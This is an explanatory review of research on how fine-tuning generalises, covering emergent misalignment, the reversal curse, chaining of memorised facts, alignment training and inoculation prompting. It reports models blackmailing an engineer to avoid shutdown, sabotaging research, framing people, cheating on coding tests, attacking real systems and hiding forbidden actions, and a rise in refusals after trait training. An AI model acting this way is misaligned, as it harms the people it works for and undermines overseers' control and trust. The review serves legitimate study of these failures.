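| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and unpopular tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and unpopular tastes as code | −0.12 |

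The fifth row is a reason for some caution, because the medical content there is identical and the cosine is still only 0.46. The directions evidently contain information about format as well as harm, so two models could share a persona feature and still have dissimilar directions overall.

Removing directions from a model provides stronger evidence. After training on medical advice, Olmo gave misaligned answers 4.5 per cent of the time. Removing its own misalignment direction reduced this to 1.3 per cent, but removing the direction found in the insecure-code model raised it to 15.3 per cent. This is one pair of datasets in one model, but if both kinds of training used the same direction, the second removal should also have reduced the rate. So no single direction controls all emergent misalignment. The broader persona account does not depend on there being one, since Wang and colleagues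 had already found a different mixture of features after training on insecure code.

Small changes to the prompt cause trouble for both accounts. When Li and colleagues added random tokens to the end of the eight standard questions, the harmfulness scores for a question varied by 52 to 74 points out of 100 on average, depending on the model. A random token says nothing about who is speaking. Distance from the training data did not predict these changes either, with correlations of about −0.1. The researchers did better with a direction $v$ fitted to the harmfulness scores of the fine-tuned model on other prompts. The product

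$$(h(x) - \mu) \cdot v$$

correlated with harmfulness at 0.53 to 0.75 for added tokens, and at 0.33 to 0.42 when they reworded the questions. The changes are therefore not pure noise. But this method needs answers from the fine-tuned model, so unlike distance it can't warn a developer before training.

### Task, topic and room for harm

Distance combines several kinds of similarity. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) separated two of them, topic and task, in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, which appeared at the machine learning conference ICML 2026 as *Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment Through the Lens of Data-Mediated Transfer*. They wrote harmful answers for three topics (medicine, finance and sports) and four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising), trained a model on each of the 12 combinations, and tested each model on all 12.

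Misalignment spread more across topics within the same task than across tasks within the same topic. A model trained to tutor badly in medicine was usually more harmful as a finance tutor than as a critic of medical texts. Training on bad advice also strongly affected tutoring, and vice versa, perhaps because the model can tell the user what to do in both. The pattern was similar when a student model learned from a misaligned teacher's harmless-looking outputs, as in subliminal learning.

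Some of the difference between tasks comes from opportunity. A model playing a villain can do little harm when summarising a passage of mathematics unless it writes nonsense. The researchers asked a judge to rate how much room each prompt left for a coherent harmful answer, and prompts with more room did produce more misalignment. But the most harmful task was typically the one in the training data, whereas opportunity alone would make the same tasks the most harmful whatever the training data were. A persona account therefore has to add that the character is tied to the task in which the model learned it.

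A second experiment shows that a behaviour can spread across topics without a persona. Askin and colleagues trained a small model from scratch on artificial sequences in which every task had two valid answers, such as the first or the last item of a list. They taught the model to give one answer everywhere, then fine-tuned it to give the other for one task in one domain, the artificial counterpart of a topic. Although neither answer is good or evil, the new choice spread widely to other domains for the same task, and much less to other tasks. This leaves spillover across tasks unexplained, such as from writing code to discussing what one would do as ruler of the world. The persona account may still help explain that.

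The artificial model also changed more broadly on tasks it had learned well, though this comparison covers only six tasks. Pre-training mattered for the hardest task. When the second answer made up 32.5 per cent of the pre-training data, it later spread to other domains at a rate of about 7 per cent, compared with 15 per cent when the model had seen only that answer in pre-training. For the easiest task, the rate stayed between 15 and 18 per cent.

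Nobody has yet tested these explanations against each other under the same conditions. Domingues and colleagues point out that each depends on its own combination of datasets, models and training methods.

### Re-alignment and the length of answers

A little further training can correct a misaligned model. Wang and colleagues trained the insecure-code version of GPT-4o on about 120 examples of secure code, which reduced misaligned answers to 0.1 per cent. Training on correct health advice worked nearly as well, reducing them to 0.5 per cent. Askin and colleagues found that training on good answers in almost any topic and task brought misalignment close to zero. If the model can still produce the original assistant character, a few good examples might be enough to bring it back.

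Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, found that one such recovery depended largely on a difference in answer length. They trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on the risky advice again. The first stage made the model misaligned, as in earlier work. About 40 safe examples reversed this, and the second round of risky advice then had almost no effect. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and risky advice could make the model misaligned again.

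The length difference does not explain the original misalignment, which appeared before the model had seen any safe answers. It does make the number of examples needed for recovery a poor measure of how deep the change goes, at least until other experiments match the lengths too. Rao and colleagues also looked for a sudden turn in the adapter's weights, which Turner and colleagues had linked to the start of misalignment. They compared each set of weights $v_t$ with those five steps earlier and later:

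$$\cos\big(v_{t+5} - v_t,\; v_{t-5} - v_t\big)$$

This measure is −1 if the weights move in a straight line and +1 if they reverse. It had one clear spike near step 200 of the first stage, but the spike did not coincide with a change in behaviour, and the later stages had none. So the model's behaviour can change without an obvious turning point in the weights.

Recovery can also be incomplete. Wang and colleagues re-aligned one version of GPT-4o with secure code and another with unrelated health advice. The health advice suppressed the model's malicious behaviour, but that version was still more likely to write insecure code than the one re-aligned with secure code.

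## When training changes too little beyond the examples

A model can also learn its training examples almost perfectly and then hardly use what it learned anywhere else. This is easiest to study with facts, because a researcher can teach a model a new fact and then ask for it in a different form. Behaviour is harder to study because nobody can list all the situations in which a model should behave well.

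### Facts that work in one direction

The best-known failure of this kind is the reversal curse. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated it by fine-tuning models on facts about fictitious celebrities. One training sentence was "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'" (quoted in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, 2024). When the researchers gave the fine-tuned models the description and asked for the name, the correct name was no more likely than a random one.

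The loss explains why this can happen. For a sentence that starts with the name, the part that matters is

$$-\log p_\theta(\text{film} \mid \text{Daphne Barrington})$$

and the loss contains no term for the name given the film. In a consistent set of beliefs, one probability would constrain the other. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely names, and that training raises the probability of this film to 0.9 after Daphne Barrington's name and leaves it at 0.0001 after every other name. Bayes's rule then gives

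$$p(\text{Daphne Barrington} \mid \text{film}) = \frac{0.9}{0.9 + 999 \times 0.0001} \approx 0.90$$

But a language model computes the two probabilities in separate runs on different inputs, and training doesn't force them to agree. In terms of the first-order formula for spillover, a gradient step on the sentence in one order apparently has almost no useful effect on the sentence in the other order.

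Changing the training can teach a model the missing direction of a fact. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model whose pre-training includes filling gaps in text, reached about 80 per cent on a reversal test on which Llama scored zero. A modified fine-tuning method then raised Llama's accuracy by about 70 points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on ordinary text and on the same text reversed, keeping names and similar phrases intact. They also explain that the problem persists after training on trillions of tokens of ordinary text because most facts are rare, so many of them may appear in only one order. These remedies show that a model can store a fact in both directions, but not that it can work out the second direction from the first, because the training now covers both.

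Models often do not have this difficulty when the information is in their prompt. Lampinen and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, built datasets isolated from what the models had learned in pre-training. They gave models the same information either in the prompt or through fine-tuning, and found that the models could generalise better from the prompt in some cases. A model that has a statement in its prompt can write down what follows from it, such as the reversed sentence, so they added these inferences to the fine-tuning data. This improved generalisation on various parts of their datasets and on other benchmarks.

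So the failure can occur even when the model is able to reason from the statement. Attention heads can retrieve any part of a statement in the prompt while the model works on the question. If the statement is stored only in the weights, the model has to produce it from a cue, and the question may not contain the cue used in training.

### Memorised facts that the model does not use

Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, looked for where this fails. They wrote questions that each tested a single fact from a biomedical or an academic database. Before training, six models with 1 to 8 billion weights could answer at most 6 per cent of the questions, so nearly all the facts were new to them.

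In a typical pair of training questions, one asks which gene or protein is expressed in the embryo (IGFBP3) and the other asks which drug targets IGFBP3 (mecasermin). The test question asks which drug targets the genes or proteins expressed in the embryo. To answer, the model must find IGFBP3 without being told to and then look up the drug. Dai and colleagues call this chaining.

After LoRA training on 1,000 facts at a time, every model could recall more than 97 per cent of them, but accuracy on questions that required chaining facts was only 8 to 18 per cent for the biomedical facts and 5 to 8 per cent for the academic ones. Larger models did not close this gap, and accuracy stayed in the same low range whether the researchers taught one model 100 facts or 10,000. The models scored 77 to 98 per cent when asked for something that two entities have in common, such as the protein that carries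 two particular drugs. This is weak evidence that they combined facts, because the protein is also the right answer to the training question about either drug alone.

When the researchers trained a fresh copy of a model on only the facts behind one question, chaining worked more often, in 30 to 61 per cent of cases, though they also marked these answers more leniently. Where chaining worked, it took longer to learn than the facts themselves. With LoRA, Qwen2.5-3B could recall the facts after about 11 passes through the data on average, but needed about 17 to answer the chaining question reliably. Full fine-tuning taught the facts in two or three passes. It roughly doubled the chaining success of the two Qwen models but did not improve that of the two Llama models.

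To find out whether the missing fact was somewhere in the model, Dai and colleagues used a test they call self-patching:

1. They gave the fine-tuned model a chaining question and saved its activations at the tokens of the first entity, here "embryo", after every layer.
2. They ran the same question again, but at one layer $t$ they replaced the activations at those tokens with the ones saved from another layer $s$.
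3. They let the model finish and checked its answer.
4. They repeated this for every pair of layers.

In symbols, each patch sets

$$h^{(t)}_{\text{embryo}} \leftarrow h^{(s)}_{\text{embryo}}$$

and changes nothing when $s = t$. The patch brings in no information from outside, because it only moves what the model has already computed for this question to a different depth. If the answer becomes right, the model contained something useful that the rest of the computation had not been using.

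The table shows accuracy on the biomedical chaining questions. For the third column, the researchers asked the model to write out two reasoning steps before answering. For the fourth, they patched in activations from an unrelated question.

| Model | No patch | Written reasoning | Unrelated patch | Best self-patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 7.8% | 13.2% | 15.0% | 44.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 11.4% | 28.8% | 18.4% | 54.2% |
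| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.4% | 39.0% | 19.4% | 50.4% |

The last column is an upper limit because it counts a question as answered if any pair of layers gives the right answer, and a model with 36 layers has 1,296 pairs. The unrelated patches went into the layer they came from, so that control had only 36 chances per question, and more chances would probably have raised its score. A fairer control varies the position of the patch. In about 500 runs in which Qwen2.5-7B had memorised its facts but never learned to chain them, self-patching at the entity recovered 64 per cent of the answers, while the same search at a random token recovered 14 per cent. Copying activations from the original single-fact question into the chaining question also worked, at much the same pairs of layers. The useful content therefore seems to be the memorised fact rather than an accident of the test prompt.

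Most of the successful patches moved activations into the middle layers, from either late or early ones. If the model retrieves IGFBP3 from "embryo" only in the late layers, too few layers remain to look up the drug. Moving the activations back to the middle gives the model more layers for that second lookup. Writing out the reasoning should help for a similar reason, since the protein's name becomes part of the text and the second lookup can start from the first layer. It is less clear why moving early activations forward helps, since the patch makes them skip several layers. Perhaps the skipped layers overwrite something useful.

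Dai and colleagues also followed the process during training. Among runs that eventually learned to chain, 73 per cent of the Llama runs and 63 per cent of the Qwen runs had a patch that fully restored the answer at the moment of memorisation. At that point, the unpatched models could answer only 12 and 5 per cent of the questions, respectively. Working patches also appeared in the runs that failed, but those models never learned to answer without one. The researchers attribute this to the loss, which is almost zero once the model can recall the fact, leaving gradients too small to change anything further.

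This fits the account of solution routes well. A model can answer a single-fact question from a fact stored at almost any depth, and the loss does not favour the depths that a second lookup could use. Gradient steps strengthen whichever storage is quickest to reach, and then they stop. The earlier letter-counting models had an old skill hidden under a wrapper, whereas here the model fails to reach new knowledge. In both cases, a test of the output alone would suggest that the skill or knowledge was absent.

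If the diagnosis is right, a loss that keeps pushing after memorisation should help. Dai and colleagues added a term that pulls the entity's activations in a middle layer towards those in a later one:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{answer}} + \lambda\, \frac{\lVert h^{\text{mid}} - h^{\text{late}} \rVert^2}{\lVert h^{\text{late}} \rVert^2}$$

Training treats $h^{\text{late}}$ as fixed, so only the layers up to the middle one adjust to this term. With $\lambda = 1$ and no chaining questions in the training data, accuracy rose from 9.6 to 18.7 per cent in Qwen2.5-3B and from 13.2 to 15.7 per cent in Llama-3.2-3B, and the models still recalled nearly all the facts. The same term applied to the tokens just before the entity had no effect. In trial runs on Qwen2.5-3B, pulling layer 18 towards layer 11 helped about as much as pulling layer 11 towards layer 18, so the benefit does not depend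 on moving late information to earlier layers. Even the best models failed on four fifths of the questions.

### Dilemmas, advice and documents

The gap between knowing a rule and acting on it is harder to measure. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to correct one kind of misconduct in its Claude models. In fictional test scenarios, a model works on its own with tools such as email and can achieve its goal unethically. In one, the model learns that an engineer who plans to shut it down is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. In the other main scenarios, it could sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

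Claude 4 models sometimes took these opportunities. Nearly all their safety training had consisted of conversations without tools, and Kutasov and colleagues think that it did not generalise to these situations, so the model fell back on what pre-training had taught it to expect of an AI in a dramatic story. In the sabotage scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude, which supports this explanation. It still misbehaved often when the AI was called Claude, so the name alone did not restore the trained behaviour.

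Training on similar scenarios barely helped. The researchers generated tens of thousands of them, then trained on about 10,000 transcripts, 30 million tokens in all, in which the model resisted the temptation. They then generated new answers with an extra instruction, for example to be open about uncertainty and to oppose deception, and removed the instruction before training. Training on these answers, which discussed the ethics of the situation instead of ignoring the temptation, worked far better.

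In a third, quite different dataset, a user faces the dilemma and asks the model for advice. The user might, for example, be able to reach a reasonable goal by getting round a safeguard. Claude wrote the first answers, then revised them to agree more closely with Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a document that sets out how the model should behave and why. The table shows Claude Sonnet 4's average rate of misconduct in the three scenarios.

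| Added training data | Tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, temptation resisted | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | 3% |
| The same, larger set | about 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users, without the final revision | not stated | 19% |

Training on the advice worked as well as training on the largest set of similar scenarios, with about a twenty-eighth of the data. Its effects also generalised further. In a separate automated audit of the model's behaviour, the version trained on advice had the best overall score for misconduct, while training on similar scenarios did not reduce misconduct. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on such scenarios, almost never resorted to blackmail in the tests, but in situations unlike those tests it misbehaved far more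 often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with the newer methods. Those two models differ in many other ways, so the audit of the experimental models is better evidence.

A developer who trained on the test scenarios and then looked only at the test results would have thought the problem was solved. The transcripts fit both a broad rule against harming people to reach a goal and a rule about ignoring compromising emails when a shutdown is near.

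The last row of the table shows that the subject of the data was not enough, since advice to users had almost no effect without the final revision. In both kinds of data, the largest improvement came from changing what the answers said while keeping the situations much the same. A likely reason is that a bare refusal requires little of the model, whereas several paragraphs of reasons add many tokens to the loss, and considerations such as honesty and consent help to predict those tokens in many different cases. This explanation is only a guess, because Kutasov and colleagues did not examine the models' internal computations.

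The researchers also trained models on documents before training them on conversations. Claude wrote hundreds of millions of tokens about its constitution in the style of blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts, along with fictional stories in which an AI behaves well. Training on a large set of these documents, followed by a short stage of ordinary chat training, reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent, although none of the stories was written specifically about blackmail. Adding about 12,000 stories to other documents reduced misconduct by a factor of between 1.3 and 3. Models learned the facts less well when the researchers rewrote the documents as questions and answers.

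A model that has memorised a constitution may not follow it. Models that recalled more of it tended to resort to blackmail less, but they had generally also trained on more documents, so the correlation does not show whether the difference came from knowing the constitution or from the additional training. The models also gave different answers to "what does Claude think" and "what do you think", and the gap persisted even in Claude Opus 4.5. This resembles the facts that a model could recall but not use, although the cause may be different.

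The researchers then trained several versions of a smaller Claude model with reinforcement learning aimed at harmless behaviour. The versions that had previously been trained on the documents kept their advantage over the one that had not. In another experiment, the researchers added descriptions of unneeded tools and more varied instructions to ordinary harmful requests. Behaviour in the test scenarios then improved slightly faster during training, which suggests that some of the original failure came from the narrow format of the safety data.

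### Documents that made little difference

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, reports a much less encouraging result. The researchers took three copies of a model the size of o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, and gave two of them midtraining, a stage between pre-training and the final training. One copy trained on 230,000 documents (roughly 340 million tokens) about AIs that choose the right action, and the other on the same number of documents about AIs that choose the wrong one. The researchers then trained all three copies to reason through mathematics, coding and similar tasks, with no safety training.

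On multiple-choice questions taken from the same scenarios as the documents, the copy trained on good documents did best and the one trained on bad documents did worst, as expected. The differences were smaller on questions from an AI safety textbook. On five of seven broader conversational tests, the copies trained on good and bad documents behaved similarly. On a sixth, which measures concern for people's long-term wellbeing, the copy trained on bad documents behaved better. On tests of models acting as agents, such as impossible coding problems that test whether a model will cheat, the average scores of the three copies did not differ significantly.

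The copies trained on either set of documents had conversation scores at least as high as the copy trained on neither. OpenAI's researchers suggest that training on documents about AI misconduct, whatever the documents say about it, may make the subject more prominent in the model, so that later training can improve its behaviour more easily. If so, the effect would come mostly from the documents' topic, with little influence from the lesson they taught.

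### Rewarding good conduct

Three months later, another OpenAI group reported broad transfer from reinforcement learning. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) wrote conversations in which a good answer requires one of 15 traits, such as truthfulness, openness to correction or caution about irreversible harm. In one, a user asks for a blog post based on a medical trial that the model supposedly cited earlier but the user cannot find. The reward depends on criteria written for each conversation, such as whether the model plainly withdraws the claim. The group replaced 5 per cent of a standard reinforcement learning programme with these conversations, and trained a comparison model on the standard programme alone with the same amount of computation.

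The model with the added conversations did better on 44 of 53 tests that other people had built for other purposes, and the average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 tests, and there was a significant decline on 3.

A stricter experiment used only conversations about health. The resulting model improved on 17 of 19 tests on other subjects. On impossible coding problems, its score for avoiding cheating rose from 0.14 to 0.40, although none of the added conversations involved code. This spread of good behaviour is the reverse of emergent misalignment, and Jagadeesh and colleagues suggest that both may come from strengthening a persona.

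They also tested whether the gains came from the conversations used in training or from the reward. When they kept the conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and following instructions, none of ten representative tests improved significantly, compared with seven under the original reward. So the subject of the conversations cannot explain the gains. This differs from the midtraining result, where documents with opposite lessons had similar effects.

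Part of the improvement is due to caution, as the model refused 24 per cent of requests on the alignment tests, compared with 13 per cent for the comparison model, and refusals in everyday conversation rose from 1.5 to 2.7 per cent. But it also scored higher on 19 of 20 tests when the researchers counted only questions that both models had answered. A model might also behave well because it recognises a test. On the 16 tests built from real users' conversations, where tests are harder to recognise, the average gain was 3.6 points, well below the overall figure.

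The group then fine-tuned the model on bad medical advice. Its score on a standard test of emergent misalignment fell by 0.08, compared with 0.36 for a model that had not gone through reinforcement learning. Because the comparison model had none, the smaller drop could be due to the traits or simply to a great deal of reinforcement learning. Resistance to harmful prompts can also depend on the pre-training checkpoint, as the experiments on Olmo 3 showed.

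Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, repeated the experiment with their own data because OpenAI has not released the original data. The main results held for GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, but were much weaker in other models. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their data were not good enough to improve those models, and that newer models have less room for improvement.

### Why the results differ

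The studies trained models on different things at different stages, and they did not compare them with the same alternatives.

| Study and data | Stage | Compared with | How far the lesson carried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kutasov and colleagues, similar scenarios | Fine-tuning | The model without them | To the test, but not to the separate audit |
| Kutasov and colleagues, advice to users | Fine-tuning | The model without it | To the test and the audit |
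| Kutasov and colleagues, documents | Before chat training | No documents | To the test, and through later training |
| OpenAI, documents about AI conduct | Before reasoning training | No documents, and documents with the opposite lesson | Mainly to questions close to the documents |
| Jagadeesh and colleagues, rewarded conversations | During reinforcement learning | Standard training of equal length | To most tests, including other subjects |

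The sharpest conflict is between OpenAI's and Anthropic's results with documents, partly because they used different comparisons. OpenAI's good documents did better than no documents in some of the conversation tests, including one on blackmail. They look ineffective mostly because the bad documents did about as well. Kutasov and colleagues describe no run with documents about badly behaved AIs, so some of the fall in blackmail they report may also come from the documents' topic. Blackmail was also one of the few tests on which OpenAI's good documents did better than its bad ones, and it is the test Anthropic used most for its own documents.

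Neither the amount of text nor the inclusion of reasons is likely to explain the difference. Both companies used more than 300 million tokens in their largest runs, and OpenAI's documents also explained why the AI had avoided the alternative. But those documents all described similar dilemmas, whereas Anthropic's covered a whole constitution in many formats and often named the model they were meant to influence. The later training differed as well. OpenAI's models were trained at length on mathematics and code, which changed their alignment scores more than the documents had. Anthropic tested whether the effect of its documents lasted through reinforcement learning that itself rewarded harmless behaviour, which is a less demanding test.

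The rewarded conversations had an advantage over both because most of the tests were run without a further stage of training in between. Training also rewarded the model's own answers, so it acted directly on the model's behaviour. With a document, as with the web pages about villains, the model must still connect the character described to the one that answers users. This may be why the same kind of lesson generalised further when taught through rewards, but no experiment has yet compared the two methods using the same model, later training and tests.

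Training against particular tests can generalise when the aim is modest. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods for ten failures, one at a time, using several benchmarks for each. The best methods also reduced the failure on a benchmark the agents had not used, in multi-turn audits, and in models up to 4.7 times larger. But improving results on a new test of deception by training against deception requires less generalisation than improving conduct in general by training against blackmail.

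Researchers at the companies that reported these successes still have doubts. In December 2026, seven months after Anthropic published its results with advice and documents, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. In the same update, Lindsey reported that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Claude Opus 4.5 had scored zero for misconduct in Anthropic's test scenarios, but Kutasov and colleagues warned at the time that this result covered only the situations they had thought to test.

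## Experiments that change how the same lesson generalises

Researchers can test whether examples alone determine what a model learns by training it on the same examples under different conditions. They have changed the instruction that accompanies the examples, the model's activations during training, and the other data in the training set. If the trained behaviour stays the same but behaviour elsewhere changes, the examples alone did not determine how the model generalised. Adding ethical reasoning to the answers, as in the previous section, is a less controlled test because it changes the examples' content.

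### Asking for the unwanted behaviour

Inoculation prompting changes the training prompts but not the answers. For example, every answer in a set of coding examples might be a cheat that returns the value needed to pass a test without solving the problem.

| | Ordinary fine-tuning | Inoculation prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Training prompt | Write a function that adds up a list. It must return 6 for [1, 2, 3]. | The same, plus an instruction to write code that passes only this test |
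| Training answer | A function that always returns 6 | A function that always returns 6 |
| Prompt in later use | No added instruction | No added instruction |

The instruction should make the cheating answer less surprising and so weaken the push from training. If $p$ is the probability of cheating and $s$ is the lead in logits of the cheating answer over the honest one, then

$$\frac{\partial(-\log p)}{\partial s} = -(1-p)$$

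Suppose a model cheats with probability 0.01 without the instruction and 0.9 with it. The initial slope is 0.99 without the instruction and 0.1 with it, so the training signal from the inoculated prompt is about a tenth as strong at first.

Two groups published inoculation prompting in October 2025. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on school mathematics problems with answers in Spanish, written in capital letters. After ordinary training, the model also answered unrelated requests in capitalised Spanish. When every training example included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model almost never used Spanish afterwards. It still often wrote in capitals, though less than after ordinary training. When the instruction was about capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish without capitals.

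They then added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to three datasets that cause emergent misalignment: insecure code, answers that game a scoring rule, and the unpopular tastes described earlier. Misalignment fell sharply in all three cases, but the inoculated models still showed the narrow behaviour when the instruction was absent. The result for tastes is the most informative because liking out-of-tune recorder solos isn't malicious, yet an instruction about malice still reduced misalignment. This suggests that training on these tastes strengthens something the model associates with malice.

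The effect is weaker in small models. In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on bad medical advice. The model gave harmful answers to about 52 per cent of new medical questions with or without inoculation, but inoculation cut its misaligned answers to general questions from 19.8 to 9.8 per cent. After training on bad legal advice, inoculation reduced the rate only from 25.3 to 16.5 per cent, and the model also learned somewhat less of the bad advice itself.

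The other October paper, by Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), also called *Inoculation Prompting*, asked whether useful skills survive. The researchers trained a pre-trained model, Qwen-2-7B, only on coding answers that cheated. With two of the four inoculation prompts they tried, it solved more problems properly than before training, presumably because it had learned to follow instructions and write valid code. They also tested three other unwanted lessons:

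- In restaurant reviews that mentioned ambience, the score was always high. The best inoculation prompt recovered most of the accuracy that a model lost by relying on this pattern.
- In a mathematics task, the user's proposed answer was always right, so the model learned to agree with users. Most prompts stating that the user was correct reduced this, but changing "Behave as if" to "Respond as if" in one of them made it much less effective.
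- In replies to Reddit posts, persuasive answers were also abusive. Four of five inoculation prompts reduced the abuse more than a safety instruction added only at test time.

As the slope calculation predicts, prompts that drew more of the unwanted behaviour from the original model generally inoculated better, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of the five cases. The fifth case does not fit the prediction, because inoculation worked even though none of the prompts made the pre-trained Qwen model cheat before training. Wichers and colleagues think this model could not yet follow the instruction. If so, it may have learned during training to connect the instruction with cheating, which the calculation leaves out.

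Inoculation has also worked when a model learns to cheat during reinforcement learning. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models which learned to cheat on coding tasks in the company's own training became broadly misaligned. Telling the models that cheating was permitted largely prevented this. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) puts the reduction in misalignment at 75 to 90 per cent. Only the instruction had changed, so the reward for cheating alone cannot explain the misalignment. But permission to cheat can also lead a model to try cheating more often during training.

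### The instruction as a trigger

A simpler explanation is that a model ties what it learns to any instruction that accompanies all its training examples. Removing the instruction would then weaken good and bad lessons alike, whatever the instruction said. In *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, Riché and Warncke looked for this effect in seven setups and concluded that it explains part of the published results, though they could not determine how much. Varying the instruction's wording sometimes restored the wanted traits, but often brought the unwanted ones back too.

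Control experiments show that this cannot be the whole explanation. Tan and colleagues wrote a placebo that closely resembled a successful instruction but did not mention errors in the code, and it failed to prevent misalignment. They also trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer in Spanish when told "You are Bob" and in capitals when told "You are Alice". After this training, "You are Bob" worked as an inoculation against Spanish about as well as an explicit instruction, although it had not worked before. "You are Alice" worked less well against capitals. The effect therefore depends on what the model associates with the words, but the association is not always enough.

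Inoculated models often still show the unwanted behaviour under some prompts. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) inoculated GPT-4.1 against insecure code with the "malicious, evil" instruction. The model still gave misaligned answers when told it was a truth-seeking AI or an honest assistant. These prompts had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

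In a more extreme experiment, a model was trained on 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, all written in an unusual format, and on 3,000 ordinary examples. After normal training, the model said its name was Hitler in 31 per cent of replies in that format. Training with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" reduced this to 1 per cent or less in seven of ten runs. Using the same prompt at test time raised the rate to close to 100 per cent, and even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" often brought the persona back. Results varied greatly between runs, and far fewer test-time prompts triggered the persona after training with a different inoculation prompt.

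A model might learn fewer triggers for misalignment if it writes the training answers itself, since the instruction then already accounts for the bad behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues tested this with deliberately false answers to trivia questions. With the original instruction present, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers about 12 per cent of the time after training on its own falsehoods and 22 per cent after training on another model's. Training on its own answers also eliminated misalignment under two similar instructions. In a related experiment, the benefit was large for DeepSeek-V3.1 but not for Qwen3-32B, so the remedy is not dependable.

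Similar activations inside the model may explain why such different sentences act as triggers. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that prompts which revive the behaviour tend to produce activations close to those of the inoculated training prompts, and that this closeness predicts revival better than similarity of wording does. An instruction and its negation share a subject and most of their words, so their activations may well be close. The evidence is correlational and covers only two behaviours in Qwen2.5 models.

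In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) reduced the problem with clean examples, which showed the wanted trait without the unwanted one. These were 5 per cent of the data, repeated until they filled a quarter of training. The researchers paired them with varied prompts that did not ask for the unwanted trait, and inoculated all other examples. In all six setups, the unwanted trait appeared less often under unrelated prompts than after ordinary inoculation, and on average the models kept more of the wanted trait. Repeating the same clean examples with the inoculation prompt attached helped less, so the benefit came partly from the varied prompts.

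Clean data can also strengthen a trigger, as in the experiments on German answers, but the effect depends on whether the clean examples include the trigger. When Dymkiewicz and colleagues paired clean answers with the inoculation prompt, the unwanted trait weakened under that prompt roughly in proportion to the share of clean answers. The small regression from earlier predicts this, because examples with the trigger but without the trait lower the output that the trigger should produce.

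Another variant, *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026), replaces the written instruction with a trained label that typed text does not seem to reproduce. It made two of three models much less likely to cheat on coding tests, but failed on the tasks about agreeing with users and giving abusive replies.

### Intervening on activations and weights

Changing a prompt also changes the example, which leaves room for an explanation based on data alone. Other methods keep every training prompt and answer the same and intervene inside the model. Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, has three steps:

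1. Researchers find directions in the activations that represent the unwanted concept.
2. During training, they remove the part of each activation that lies along those directions.
3. After training, they stop removing it and test the model on new inputs.

If the columns of $V$ are the directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others, the second step replaces an activation $h$ with

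$$\tilde h = h - V V^{T} h$$

For $h = (3, 4)$ and a single direction $(0, 1)$, the result is $(3, 0)$. Changing the second number no longer affects the loss, so gradient steps cannot lower the loss by strengthening the concept at that layer. They may still strengthen it in later layers, or along a direction that the researchers missed. Missing a direction is a real risk for emergent misalignment, since Li and colleagues found that its directions differ between datasets.

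Riché and colleagues compared concept ablation with several other methods in nine setups, each with one wanted and one unwanted trait. The unwanted traits included sycophancy, hate speech and emergent misalignment. On average, concept ablation was worse than the best alternatives at balancing keeping the wanted trait against suppressing the unwanted one. It did slightly better than inoculation prompting in three setups where no prompt could draw out the unwanted trait before fine-tuning. Removing a concept can therefore change what a model learns from identical data, but it does not precisely isolate the intended lesson.

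Preventative steering does the opposite, adding the unwanted direction during training and removing it afterwards. If the activations already contain "evil", changing the weights to produce it reduces the training loss less. Kaczér and colleagues calculated this direction from the average difference between a model's answers under an evil instruction and under a helpful one. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B on insecure code, steering cut misaligned answers from 4.0 to 0.1 per cent. It barely changed the rate of harmful answers to new coding questions, which was about 51 per cent with steering and 52 per cent without. This is close to the ideal test because the training examples were the same and the coding behaviour was nearly the same, but the model behaved differently elsewhere. However, each figure comes from a single run.

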